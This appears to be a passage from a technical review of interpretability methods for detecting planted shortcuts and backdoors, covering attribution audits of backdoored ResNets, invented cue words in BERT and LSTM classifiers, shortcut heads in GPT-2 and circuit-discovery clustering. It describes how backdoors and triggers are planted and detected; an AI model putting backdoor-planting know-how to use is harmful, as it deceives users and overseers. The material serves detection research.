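Experimenters who plant a cue know which inputs contain it, so they can also test input-level detection. A method passes if its scores separate the inputs on which the network uses the cue from the rest. Denain and Steinhardt (2022) ran both kinds of test on the same networks in *Auditing Visualizations* and found that a method can do well at one level and badly at the other.

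### Comparing a network with normal copies

Denain and Steinhardt trained 12 normal copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They compared these with 24 anomalous ResNet-50 networks. Ten of the 24 had stark faults, most of which clearly lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. The other 14 had subtler ones:

- Six had a backdoor, which is a shortcut that an attacker plants on purpose. They gave a preset answer whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appeared in the image.
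- Four had trained on images with the number of the image's class printed in the bottom right corner. The share of training images with a number was 10%, 30%, 50% or 100%.
- Three had seen no images of one class, and one had trained on photographs with blurred faces.

For an image $x$, let $z$ be the heatmap from the network under test and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ the heatmaps from the normal copies. The anomaly score is

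$$A(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}$$

where $d$ measures how different two pictures look to people. A score near 1 means that the heatmap differs from the normal ones about as much as they differ from each other.

For the model-level test, Denain and Steinhardt averaged this score over 50 random photographs and counted a network as detected if its average exceeded that of every normal copy. For the input-level test, they computed the AUROC of the anomaly score on 40 images where the network should behave abnormally, such as images with the trigger, and 40 ordinary ones. With so few images, values between 0.4 and 0.6 are indistinguishable from guessing.

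| Method | Backdoored networks detected (of 6) | Printed-number networks detected (of 4) | AUROC for images with a trigger | AUROC for images with a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.69–0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 4 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.42–0.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.53–0.55 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.51–0.70 |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM. None of the methods detected the networks with a missing class or blurred faces.

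Integrated gradients failed to identify five of the six backdoored networks, but it separated images containing the trigger from ordinary ones almost perfectly. The model-level test used ordinary photographs, as an auditor without the trigger would. A backdoored network behaves almost normally on these, so the heatmaps showed little sign of the backdoor.

The high AUROCs for triggers may be largely due to the networks predicting different classes. Each heatmap is computed for the class its network predicts, and on an image with a trigger, the backdoored network predicts the attacker's class while the normal copies predict another. Comparing the predictions would reveal this difference without any heatmap. The printed number presumably matched the object, so all the networks would mostly predict the same class. This makes the number a better test of whether attributions reveal a change of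 strategy. For networks trained with the number on 10% to 50% of images, only integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did consistently better than chance.

For the network that had seen the number on every training image, the AUROC of integrated gradients fell to 0.42, which surprised Denain and Steinhardt. With another measure of visual difference, the AUROC was 0.35, which means that the images without a number tended to look stranger than those with one. This may be because the network never learned to classify images without a number, which would make its heatmaps look abnormal on ordinary images too. Its low accuracy on ordinary photographs fits this explanation. The test works only if the network behaves normally on some inputs.

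Denain and Steinhardt designed the tests to be easy, so a failure is more informative than a success. Normal networks in practice differ in more than their random seed, and half of the backdoors came from altering 30% to 50% of the training images. The comparison also needs a set of normal networks, which may not exist for a large new model. (Methods based on influence functions look for backdoors in the training examples instead.)

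The comparison with normal copies solves one problem from the earlier tests. An edge detector, which ignores the network, gives the same picture for every copy, so it could not pass. But it does well when the test is to locate the trigger. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) compared 16 attribution methods with an edge detector on two networks with patch triggers. According to Denain and Steinhardt's summary, most methods roughly located the patch but did not beat the edge detector.

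Backdoored models are sometimes easier to identify when they process other kinds of data. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, describes a detector that compares attributions from clean and backdoored models. The detector reached an AUROC of up to 0.99 on models that recognise malicious PDF files. According to the report, the approach may not suit object detection, where triggers usually leave no clear anomaly in the attributions.

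### A cue word that depends on another word

Cues in text often consist of several words. Earlier studies had found that film-review classifiers largely ignore the review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", although "3" on its own is no sign of a bad review. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted cues of this kind in three collections of texts: short film-review sentences, full film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They used invented words that did not occur in the original texts, in three arrangements:

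- In the single-word shortcut, one invented word indicates one label and another indicates the other.
- In the token-in-context shortcut, the same indicator words count only if a third invented word, the context word, also appears in the text.
- In the ordered-pair shortcut, both indicators appear and the first one determines the label.

The token-in-context shortcut contains a gate. If a network has learned the task as intended by the experimenters, its answer is

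$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the indicator's label} & \text{if the context word is present with an indicator} \\ \text{the review's own sentiment} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To create the training data, Bastings and colleagues copied randomly chosen texts, inserted the shortcut words into the copies and set the labels to match the shortcut. The copies made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-word shortcuts, they also inserted only one of the words into some original texts and left the labels unchanged. They then trained BERT (a transformer) and an LSTM (an older design that reads a text word by word) on this data.

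Two checks showed that the networks had learned the shortcuts. On test texts whose labels followed the shortcut, the networks were at least 99.7% accurate, while networks trained on the original data scored 50%. On ordinary texts, training with the shortcut lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on average. Sarpong and Commey consider this procedure important because it establishes what the model relies on, which cannot be established from people's judgements about which words are important.

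These checks do not fully establish the gate, however. A network that followed the indicator and ignored the context word would pass both, because the shortcut texts always contain both words and the ordinary test texts contain neither. The gate is still likely, because such a network would have made mistakes on training texts that contained the indicator without the context word. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this doubt by using small networks built by hand. In one design, a yes-or-no feature selects which of two weights the network applies to a number, so the correct attribution follows from the weights.

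### How the ranking of methods changes

Bastings and colleagues ranked the words of each text by attribution and compared the top of the ranking with the planted words. Precision is the share of planted words that appear among the top $k$, where $k$ is the number of planted words in the shortcut:

$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(x) \cap \mathrm{planted}(x)|}{k}$$

Here $D$ is the set of test texts. The other measure, mean rank, is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all the planted words. Its best possible value is 1 for a single word and 2 for a pair.

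The table shows precision for full film reviews. "Gradient norm" is the length of the gradient for each word. Integrated gradients used a mask or "unknown word" symbol as its reference, and LIME used 3,000 variants of each review.

| Method | BERT, single word | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single word | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
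| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

With a single cue word, seven of the eight combinations of method and model score almost perfectly, so a test that used only this shortcut would hardly distinguish the methods. On the gated shortcut, scores range from 0.35 to 0.87. On the LSTM, gradient times input is the worst of the four methods for the token in context and the best for the ordered pair. The gradient norm is the best method for BERT on all three shortcuts, but on the LSTM it does poorly on both two-word shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that BERT's residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy.

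A method that always finds one word of a two-word shortcut and misses the other gets a precision of 0.50. The mean rank measures how badly it misses. For the token-in-context shortcut in full reviews, gradient times input on the LSTM had a mean rank of 212, compared with 161 for a random ranking. A method can do worse than random if it gives one of the words a strongly negative score, since negative scores go to the bottom of the ranking. Someone reading only the top might see the indicator word but not the context word it depends on, or the reverse.

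Agreement between the shortcut and the intended mechanism is probably not the main reason attribution methods miss the gate. In the three-variable model, the gate gets no credit when the two agree. The same could happen in the film-review tests, where the planted words should agree with the review about half the time. But Bastings and colleagues got very similar results when they chose planted words that contradicted every review.

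Small changes in the settings mattered about as much as the choice of method. BERT represents each word by 768 numbers, so the gradient for each word also has 768 numbers, which the user has to reduce to one. Using their average instead of the gradient vector's length lowered the precision for the token in context shortcut in full reviews from 0.87 to 0.38, presumably because positive and negative numbers cancel. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2021), who used averages, found single planted words only 12% to 13% of the time.

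For integrated gradients on BERT, precision depended heavily on the reference input. In the same test, it was 0.62 with the mask symbol, 0.47 with the padding symbol and 0.35 with all zeros, the same as for gradient times input. Explaining the output probability instead of the raw score reduced precision with the mask symbol from 0.62 to 0.34. Using 1,000 steps along the path instead of 100 rarely helped. LIME was also sensitive to how it removed words. On the short sentences, its precision for the token in context was 0.88 when it replaced words with the "unknown word" symbol and 0.62 with the mask symbol.

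Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm for finding simple combinations of words in BERT. Their evidence comes from one training run per network, and the shortcut was active in every text they scored. They did not score texts with an indicator but no context word, where a network that switches between mechanisms should ignore the indicator. Their results therefore show which methods find the indicator and the context word when the shortcut is active, but not which ones can detect whether it is active. Invented words might also get high scores because they are unusual, as watermarks did in Clark and colleagues' experiment.

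High scores for both words would also not show that one controls the other. That would require scores for their interaction. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) points out that popular attribution methods mostly ignore interactions, and Bastings and colleagues left methods that score them for later work.

### Attention heads that commit to a label early

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) compared active and inactive cues. They trained GPT-2 to classify two-sentence extracts from film reviews. In the training data, one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. They then ran the model on each test review with its original name and with each of the planted names.

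When 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, putting the "bad" actor into positive reviews lowered accuracy on those reviews from 84% to 54%. Putting the "good" actor into negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model got almost every conflict input wrong. A name that appeared in just 0.1% of the training reviews and matched the label only 80% of the time still lowered accuracy by 4 points.

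Eshuijs and colleagues looked for the components responsible using path patching, a version of activation patching that controls which later components receive the replaced value. They replaced the activations caused by a planted name with those caused by a random name of the same length and gender. A few attention heads in the last two layers had the largest direct effect on the answer. These heads attended more to planted names than to random ones and pushed the answer towards the label that went with the name. The information these heads used came mainly from the feed-forward layers at the name's position, especially the first one.

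GPT-2 processes each position using only the words up to that point, so the information at the name's position cannot depend on anything later in the review. In this sense, the heads select a label early. When Eshuijs and colleagues restored only these pathways in reviews with a random name, they reproduced 57% of the planted name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, so the pathways account for much of the shortcut's effect but not all.

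Head-based Token Attribution (HTA) turns this finding into an attribution method. It first selects the set $\mathcal{H}$ of heads whose output at the final position $T$ changes the difference between the two labels' scores by more than a threshold. It then scores the token (a word or part of a word) at position $i$ by

$$\mathrm{HTA}_i = \sum_{(l,h)\in\mathcal{H}} A^{l,h}_{T,i}\;\big(x_i^{l-1} W^{l,h}\big)\cdot(u_A - u_B)$$

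Here $x_i^{l-1}$ is the model's internal vector for token $i$ just before layer $l$, and $W^{l,h}$ is the matrix that head $h$ applies to the vectors it reads. The dot product with $u_A - u_B$ measures how much the result favours label A over label B. The attention weight $A^{l,h}_{T,i}$ is the fraction of the result that the head passes on. So a token scores highly if it already carries label information and a head copies that information to the position where the model answers.

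Eshuijs and colleagues compared HTA with integrated gradients and LIME on 1,000 positive reviews per test set. They scored the name in each review twice, once with the "bad" actor and once with a random name. HTA and LIME had similar AUROCs, both higher than that of integrated gradients. HTA usually left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, which makes it easier to choose a threshold from a small sample. It also takes much less compute, since it needs one run of the model per review while LIME needs at least 1,000.

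This comparison has the negative cases that the earlier text experiment lacked. However, it counts every review that contains the planted name as a positive case, whether or not the name changed the answer. In the model described above, the "bad" actor reduced accuracy on positive reviews by 30 points, so most of those reviews probably got the same answer with either name. A perfect AUROC would mean that HTA always detects the name, but it would not show in which reviews the name changed the answer. The user also has to know which words are names.

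Switching off the selected heads reduced the average loss of accuracy on conflict inputs from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on reviews with the original names by less than one point. This supports the claim that the heads carry the shortcut. It is less clear whether the model alternates between the shortcut and the intended mechanism. The extra attention to planted names could act as a gate, but the heads' outputs add to everything else the model has computed. The model might instead blend the two mechanisms, with a planted name pushing every review equally far towards one label and changing the answer only when the rest of the evidence is weak.

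A mechanism of this kind can also arise without being planted. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that open-weight language models complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird", although "cannot" reduces their preference for such answers. Switching off some attention modules largely restored the expected preference. This looks like blending, with a shortcut outweighing a working negation mechanism.

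HTA finds where label information is stored, which is not always at the word that produced it. In a review that ended with "4/10", it scored "10" highest, because the rating is complete only at that point. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that a model that has read a whole sentence properly might store its conclusion at the final full stop. HTA would then highlight the full stop, which could be mistaken for a shortcut. They tested only actors' names. When planted names were rare in training, the most important head barely distinguished them from random names.

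### Unusual reliance on the image or the text

A detector can also compare an input with other inputs to the same model, so it doesn't need normal copies. Counterfactual Modality Attribution, which flagged unusual shares of image and text in *Which Modality Decides?*, works this way.

The method starts by searching for a counterfactual, a similar image and text that together make the classifier change its answer. Generative models propose the edits, and the classifier's scores guide the search. The original and edited versions can then be combined in four ways. Let $v(S)$ be the log-odds of the original answer when the parts in $S$ are original and the rest are edited, with $I$ for the image and $T$ for the text. The three scores are

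$$\Phi_I = v(I) - v(\varnothing), \qquad \Phi_T = v(T) - v(\varnothing), \qquad \Phi_{IT} = v(I,T) - v(I) - v(T) + v(\varnothing)$$

They add up to the difference between the original and the fully edited input. The interaction $\Phi_{IT}$ is zero if the image and text contribute independently. Ordinary Shapley values would hide this interaction by splitting it equally between the image and the text.

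The next step compares the three scores with those of a reference population of other inputs. After putting the scores on a common scale, the method measures the distance from the new input to its 25th nearest neighbour in the population. It flags the input if this distance is among about the largest 10%. The reference populations in the experiments included four examples of each shortcut. Using the 25th neighbour instead of the nearest prevents these few from making a shortcut look normal, but a shortcut that occurs in more than 25 reference inputs could still look normal.

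The classifiers used Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. The first task was to name a handwritten digit accompanied by a text record, and the researchers planted a small corner marker in 2% of the images and a telltale line in 2% of the texts. The second task was to tell normal from abnormal chest X-rays, and they planted a hospital marker in 6% of the images. They counted as positive only those shortcut cases in which the classifier followed the cue against the other evidence, which is a stricter standard than the presence of a name.

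| Task and cue | Image share | Text share | Interaction share | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no cue | 39.6% | 41.2% | 19.2% | 0% |
| Digits, cue in image | 74.9% | 15.2% | 10.0% | 100% |
| Digits, cue in text | 8.0% | 72.9% | 19.1% | 73.8% |
| X-rays, no cue | 18.8% | 71.7% | 9.4% | 0% |
| X-rays, cue in image | 77.7% | 15.7% | 6.6% | 100% |

The groups were very small, with at most 15 inputs for the digits and 10 for the X-rays. Each figure averages three runs of the method, so 73.8% corresponds to 31 of 42 explanations of 14 inputs. A larger sample would probably contain false alarms, because the threshold is designed to flag several per cent of ordinary inputs. When the researchers doubled the threshold to 20%, the method flagged 81.0% of the text cases, with false-alarm rates of 4.4% for digits and 6.7% for X-rays.

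The new method's success at detection mostly does not depend on its counterfactuals. InterSHAP, an earlier method that also separates interactions from the contributions of image and text, had an AUROC of 0.985 on digits and 1.000 on X-rays, against 0.987 and 1.000 for the new method. Gradient times input scored 0.713 and 0.460 with the same reference inputs and distance measure. The counterfactuals helped more with finding the cue inside the image. The edited region's overlap with the digit marker was 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.56 for the best competing method. The new method takes 45 to 71 seconds of computation per input.

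The method depends on the shortcut changing how much the model relies on the image relative to the text. In both tasks, the cue in the image drew the model away from the text, which made the affected inputs easy to recognise. A marker that replaced other evidence within the same image could leave the three scores almost unchanged. This might happen when CLIP reads the word "Goose" instead of recognising the cat. The evaluation also left out cases where the shortcut agreed with the other evidence, so the answer was correct and no error revealed the shortcut.

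## Circuit experiments on inputs handled by different mechanisms

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is enough to reproduce a behaviour. If a language model handles some inputs by one mechanism and the rest by another, the two groups should depend on at least partly different circuits. Comparing circuits is therefore another way to look for switching, but the standard methods make this difficult because they return a single circuit for a whole dataset.

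### From attribution scores to one circuit

These methods treat the network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and feed-forward layers, and the edges are the direct connections between them. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has about 32,000 edges, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about a million. For each prompt $x$ in a dataset $D$, the method gives every edge $e$ a score $s(e;x)$ for how much the answer depends on it, and then averages the scores:

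$$\bar s(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} s(e;x)$$

The edges with the highest averages (the top 5%, say) form the circuit.

The methods compute the scores differently. Direct patching applies activation patching to each edge, taking the new value from a counterfactual prompt, such as a different sum of the same form. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead uses gradients to estimate the effect of each patch, which is faster, and EAP-IG improves that estimate with integrated gradients.

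Researchers check a circuit $C$ by leaving its edges intact and giving every other edge its value from the counterfactual prompt. Let $m(C)$ be the resulting score for the right answer minus the score for a wrong one, averaged over prompts. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $G$ is the whole network and $\varnothing$ is the network with every edge replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the network's full preference for the right answer, and 0 means that it does no better than replacing everything. Values above 1 and below 0 are possible, since a circuit can outperform the whole network or do worse than the empty circuit.

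Averaging edge scores across prompts treats all the prompts as examples of one computation. Suppose half the prompts use one set of edges, the other half use another set, and each edge scores 1 on its own prompts and 0 on the others. All these edges average ½, far above the unused ones, so the circuit contains both sets and works on every prompt. But if a shortcut handles only 2% of the prompts, its edges average 0.02 and may be left out of the circuit. Faithfulness would barely drop, because the circuit still works on the other 98%.

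### A single circuit for two tasks

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by mixing tasks. In the arithmetic task, the model completes a sum. In entity binding, it reads which object is in each box, then names the object in one of them. In indirect object identification, it completes a sentence like "When Ana and Tom met, Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Ana". In sequence completion, it continues a repeating list of names.

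Each pair of tasks has three circuits, one found from prompts of the first task, one from prompts of the second, and one from an even mix. Each circuit was found using 600 prompts (200 with direct patching, which is much slower) and contains 5% of the edges. Each cell of the table gives a circuit's faithfulness on the first task and then on the second.

| Model and method | Tasks | Circuit from first task | Circuit from second task | Circuit from mix |
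|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, EAP-IG | arithmetic, entity binding | 0.92 / −0.17 | 0.12 / 0.60 | 0.92 / 0.70 |
| Llama 8B, EAP | arithmetic, entity binding | 0.92 / −0.13 | 0.02 / 0.49 | 0.71 / 0.08 |
| GPT-2, EAP-IG | indirect object, sequence | 0.63 / 0.24 | −0.47 / 0.60 | 0.63 / 0.63 |
| GPT-2, direct patching | indirect object, sequence | 0.82 / 0.14 | −0.15 / 0.56 | 0.84 / 0.46 |

In the first row, the arithmetic circuit is worse than no circuit at all for entity binding. The mixed circuit matches the arithmetic circuit on arithmetic and outperforms the entity-binding circuit on entity binding. A circuit with high faithfulness can therefore implement more than one mechanism. Both tasks here are intended behaviours, but averaging would treat an intended mechanism and a shortcut the same way.

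The mixed circuit in the first row gets its faithfulness mostly from edges that the single-task circuits also contain. Of its edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic one, 55% only in the entity-binding one, and 2% in neither. So mixing the tasks did not reveal a third mechanism that serves both. The tasks also don't need equal shares of the data. On GPT-2, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the dedicated circuit's faithfulness on indirect objects when those prompts made up only 30% of the data.

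The second row is an exception. With EAP, the mixed circuit works for arithmetic but not for entity binding. Rai and colleagues conclude that circuit discovery can mix mechanisms without this showing in the faithfulness score, but that it doesn't always do so.

### Errors in attribution patching

The two Llama rows differ only in how the method estimates the edge scores. EAP's estimates were often poor in these experiments. Rai and colleagues found circuits for variants of the four tasks, and 17 of the 59 from EAP had a faithfulness below 0.3 even on the kind of prompt used to find them. All 69 from EAP-IG were above 0.3.

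Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse where such errors come from. Let $\delta$ be the change that a patch makes to a component's output $h$, which attribution patching multiplies by the slope of the output measure $m$. The error of this estimate is

$$\Delta_h - \hat\Delta_h = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{smaller terms}$$

where $\Delta_h$ is the true effect, $\hat\Delta_h$ the estimate and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $m$ with respect to $h$. The main error thus depends on how the rest of the network bends in response to the patch. Earlier corrections looked at curvature inside the patched component, but Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation between the two kinds of curvature (0.04). Using the component's own curvature as a correction produced errors above 750%.

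The correction adds the quadratic term to the estimate, which takes one more backward pass. A second version splits the patch into several smaller steps and corrects the estimate for each. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
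|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama 8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia 410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The correction works very well in the first two settings and hardly at all for factual recall. In the last setting, the patch is so large that a single step overshoots and makes the result worse.

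A steep gate is a hard case for these methods. Suppose $m(h) = 1/(1+e^{-20(h-1/2)})$ and a patch moves $h$ from 0 to 1, so that the gate opens and the true effect is almost exactly 1. The curve is nearly flat at $h=0$, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 0.001. The one-step correction raises this only to 0.01, because the curvature there is also tiny. Five steps give 0.86, because some of them fall where the gate is opening.

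Zhang and Wang also propose a score that warns of untrustworthy estimates:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta_h|}$$

In the gate example $\tilde R$ is 10, far above the suggested threshold of 0.3, so the score would flag the estimate even though the one-step correction barely improves it. On Pythia 410M, this threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were wrong by that much. In GPT-2, it also caught an error for a head that detects repeated names. The head ranks 7th by true effect, but attribution patching underestimated its effect more than fourfold and ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th, so a circuit that keeps only the top 20 heads would now include it.

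Another approach is to measure a few effects exactly and use the errors to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, attribution patching's errors have the same sign for many components. They measured a small sample of components by real patching, took the median error, and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. This lowered the error by up to 26% compared with using the same computation to check the largest estimates.

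Zhang and colleagues also found that a component's error tends to recur across prompts within a task. Corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion. In a network that alternates between mechanisms, a correction learned mostly from one kind of prompt may be wrong for the other, because a head's error could be quite different when a gate is open and when it is closed. Zhang and colleagues require representative measurements for this reason. They also caution that accurate scores for single components do not guarantee a faithful circuit, since the components may interact.

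### Variants of one task

Differences in how a network handles examples of a single task are more relevant to detecting shortcuts than differences in mechanism between two tasks, which are unsurprising. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks, changing the difficulty (two people or three), the wording or order, or the type of label (names or letters). They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant, then tested that circuit on the other variants of the same task.

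Transfer from variant $i$ to variant $j$ fails if the circuit from $i$ does clearly worse on $j$'s prompts than $j$'s own circuit:

$$F_j(C_j) - F_j(C_i) > \max(\epsilon_i, \epsilon_j)$$

Here $F_j$ is faithfulness on the test prompts of variant $j$. The noise level $\epsilon$ measures how much a circuit's faithfulness varies when the researchers resample its 200 test prompts. They compared 136 pairs across three models:

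| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 |
| Only one circuit transfers | 86 |
| Neither circuit transfers | 7 |

One-way transfer is ambiguous because one circuit may contain the other's mechanism and more. Still, the differences in faithfulness can be large. On questions about the last of eight boxes, Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for the first box had a faithfulness of 0.27, compared with 0.93 for its circuit for the last box.

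Rai and colleagues treat failure in both directions as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms. Three of the seven pairs that failed in both directions compare names with letter labels in indirect object identification, one in each model. Another compares sentences about three people with sentences that have extra text in the middle. The other three compare questions about the last box with questions about earlier boxes.

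In three of the seven pairs, one of the two failures exceeds the noise level by 2 points or less on a 100-point scale. The noise level is based on resampling only the test prompts with the circuit held fixed, so it omits variation from circuit discovery. Circuits found from two halves of the same variant's data shared only 58% of their combined edges, so repeating discovery could move the borderline pairs into another row of the table. Even a clear failure may reflect different circuits that compute the same thing.

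### Clustering prompts before averaging

In practice nobody knows in advance which variants matter. Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts first and finding a circuit for each group. Their method, DCD-Cluster, does this without access to the task or variant labels:

1. Compute the edge scores $s(e;x)$ for each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total absolute score. Each prompt becomes a long list of ones and zeros.
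3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the prompts differ most.
4. Choose the number of groups $K$ and cluster the prompts with k-means.
5. Run ordinary circuit discovery on each cluster, averaging only over the prompts in it.

To choose $K$, they use the gap statistic, which compares how tight the clusters are with how tight they would be in random data.

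Circuits can look specialised just because there are several of them, so the researchers also split the prompts at random into groups matching the clusters in number and size, and found a circuit for each group. When the prompts came from a mixture of tasks, every cluster contained prompts from a single task, for all three models. On GPT-2, circuits from the sequence clusters were faithful on sequence prompts but had near-zero faithfulness on almost all the indirect-object prompts, and circuits from the indirect-object clusters showed the reverse pattern. Each random group contained prompts from both tasks, and its circuit worked on both.

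Comparing the words in the prompts would presumably also separate sums from sentences about two people, though, so variants of one task are a harder test. For the seven pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit transferred to the other, all the indirect-object prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with about 50% for random groups. In four of the seven pairs, circuits from different clusters clearly covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker pattern. Random groups also produced such a split in two of the seven.

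For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random groups. On tasks with two or three variants, the gap statistic typically chose about ten clusters, so the researchers instead set $K$ to the true number of variants, which someone looking for an unknown shortcut would not know.

The clusters can also separate prompts that the network handles in nearly the same way. On Llama, sums written in symbols and sums written in words fell into two perfectly separate clusters. But when each kind's circuit was tested on the other kind's prompts, it scored within 0.03 of the circuit found from those prompts. Clusters of heatmaps have the same problem, since attributions can differ because of the inputs as well as the strategies. Rai and colleagues therefore present the clusters as hypotheses. Testing each cluster's circuit on the other clusters' prompts can provide some evidence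 for them.

### One circuit for each prompt

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging across prompts. Its method, ACC++, is designed to explain why an attention head attended from one word to another. It breaks the internal vector at each word into contributions from earlier components, then breaks each contribution into directions that the head is sensitive to. It ranks these pieces, called signals, with integrated gradients and removes them one by one until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit, and the method repeats the process for the earlier heads that produced them.

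The researchers applied this to indirect object identification and clustered the prompts by how many signals their circuits shared. GPT-2's circuits split cleanly by whether the person who receives the object is named first or second in the opening clause. In Pythia 160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed many small clusters that followed the wording of the prompt. Someone checking for alternation in one model therefore can't assume that the task will divide the same way it did in another.

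In GPT-2, the same head copies the right name to the output in both groups of prompts, but it receives very different signals in each. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A rule like "take the second name" would always fail on these prompts, so if GPT-2 does use it, something must restrict it to the other group.

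Rai and colleagues tested the same distinction on GPT-2 and found a less clean separation. The circuit from prompts where the correct name comes second was almost as faithful on the other group as that group's own circuit (0.55 against 0.59). Transfer in the opposite direction was poor (0.52 against 0.85). These findings are compatible with the ACC++ result, because Rai and colleagues' circuits show only which components are connected, whereas ACC++ also shows what kind of signal passes between them. If two mechanisms used the same connections to carry different information, they would look like one circuit in Rai and colleagues' analysis but two in ACC++.

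The extra detail can also exaggerate differences. When Franco and colleagues gave a multilingual model the task in four languages, the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, although their components were largely the same. A model can represent French and English words differently while using the same strategy. The signal descriptions are also tentative, since a language model wrote and judged them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 passed a statistical test of whether the description fitted. A more direct test of the two mechanisms would give the name-copying head one group's signal on the other group's prompts and check whether it picks the wrong name.

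### Assigning inputs to different algorithms

Swapping signals in this way is the basis of a measure called interchange intervention accuracy. It tests a hypothesis about what some part of a network represents. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm $A$ with an intermediate variable $P$, and guesses that a part $h$ of the network $N$ stores $P$. For a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, they overwrite $h$ with its value on $s$ and check whether the network now gives the answer that the algorithm gives when $P$ takes its value from $s$:

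$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[N(b;\,h\leftarrow h(s)) = A(b;\,P\leftarrow P(s))\big]$$

The result is the fraction of pairs in $D$ on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could perfectly compute the sum $X+Y+Z$ of any three numbers from 1 to 10. Suppose the network runs on the base input $2+3+4$, but its hidden activation $h$ is replaced with the value from the source input $6+1+9$. If $h$ stores only $X$, the network should output $6+3+4=13$. If $h$ stores $X+Y$, the output should be $7+4=11$, and if it stores $Y+Z$, $2+10=12$. If $h$ stores the whole sum, the output should be 16.

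For each hypothesis and layer, the researchers used training to look for 256 directions in the network's internal state that behave like $P$. Up to layer 4, they could find and swap each of the three numbers separately, so no adding had happened yet. By layer 11, they could swap only the whole sum. In between, $X+Y$ was the most accurate partial sum, but it was not fully accurate. The hypothesis that $h$ stores the whole sum was perfectly accurate at every layer, because it doesn't specify the intermediate steps.

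An accuracy of 70%, say, could mean that the hypothesis is right for 70% of inputs or that it is a misleading description of all of them. Pîslar and colleagues deal with this by combining several algorithms, each responsible for its own region $\Delta_j$ of the inputs:

$$A^*(x) = A_j(x) \quad\text{if } x \in \Delta_j$$

In a combined model, for example, the network might add $X$ and $Y$ first when $X\le 3$, add $Y$ and $Z$ first when $X$ is 4 to 6, and add all three at once when $X$ is larger. This is pure alternation between mechanisms, with the region of $X$ acting as the gate.

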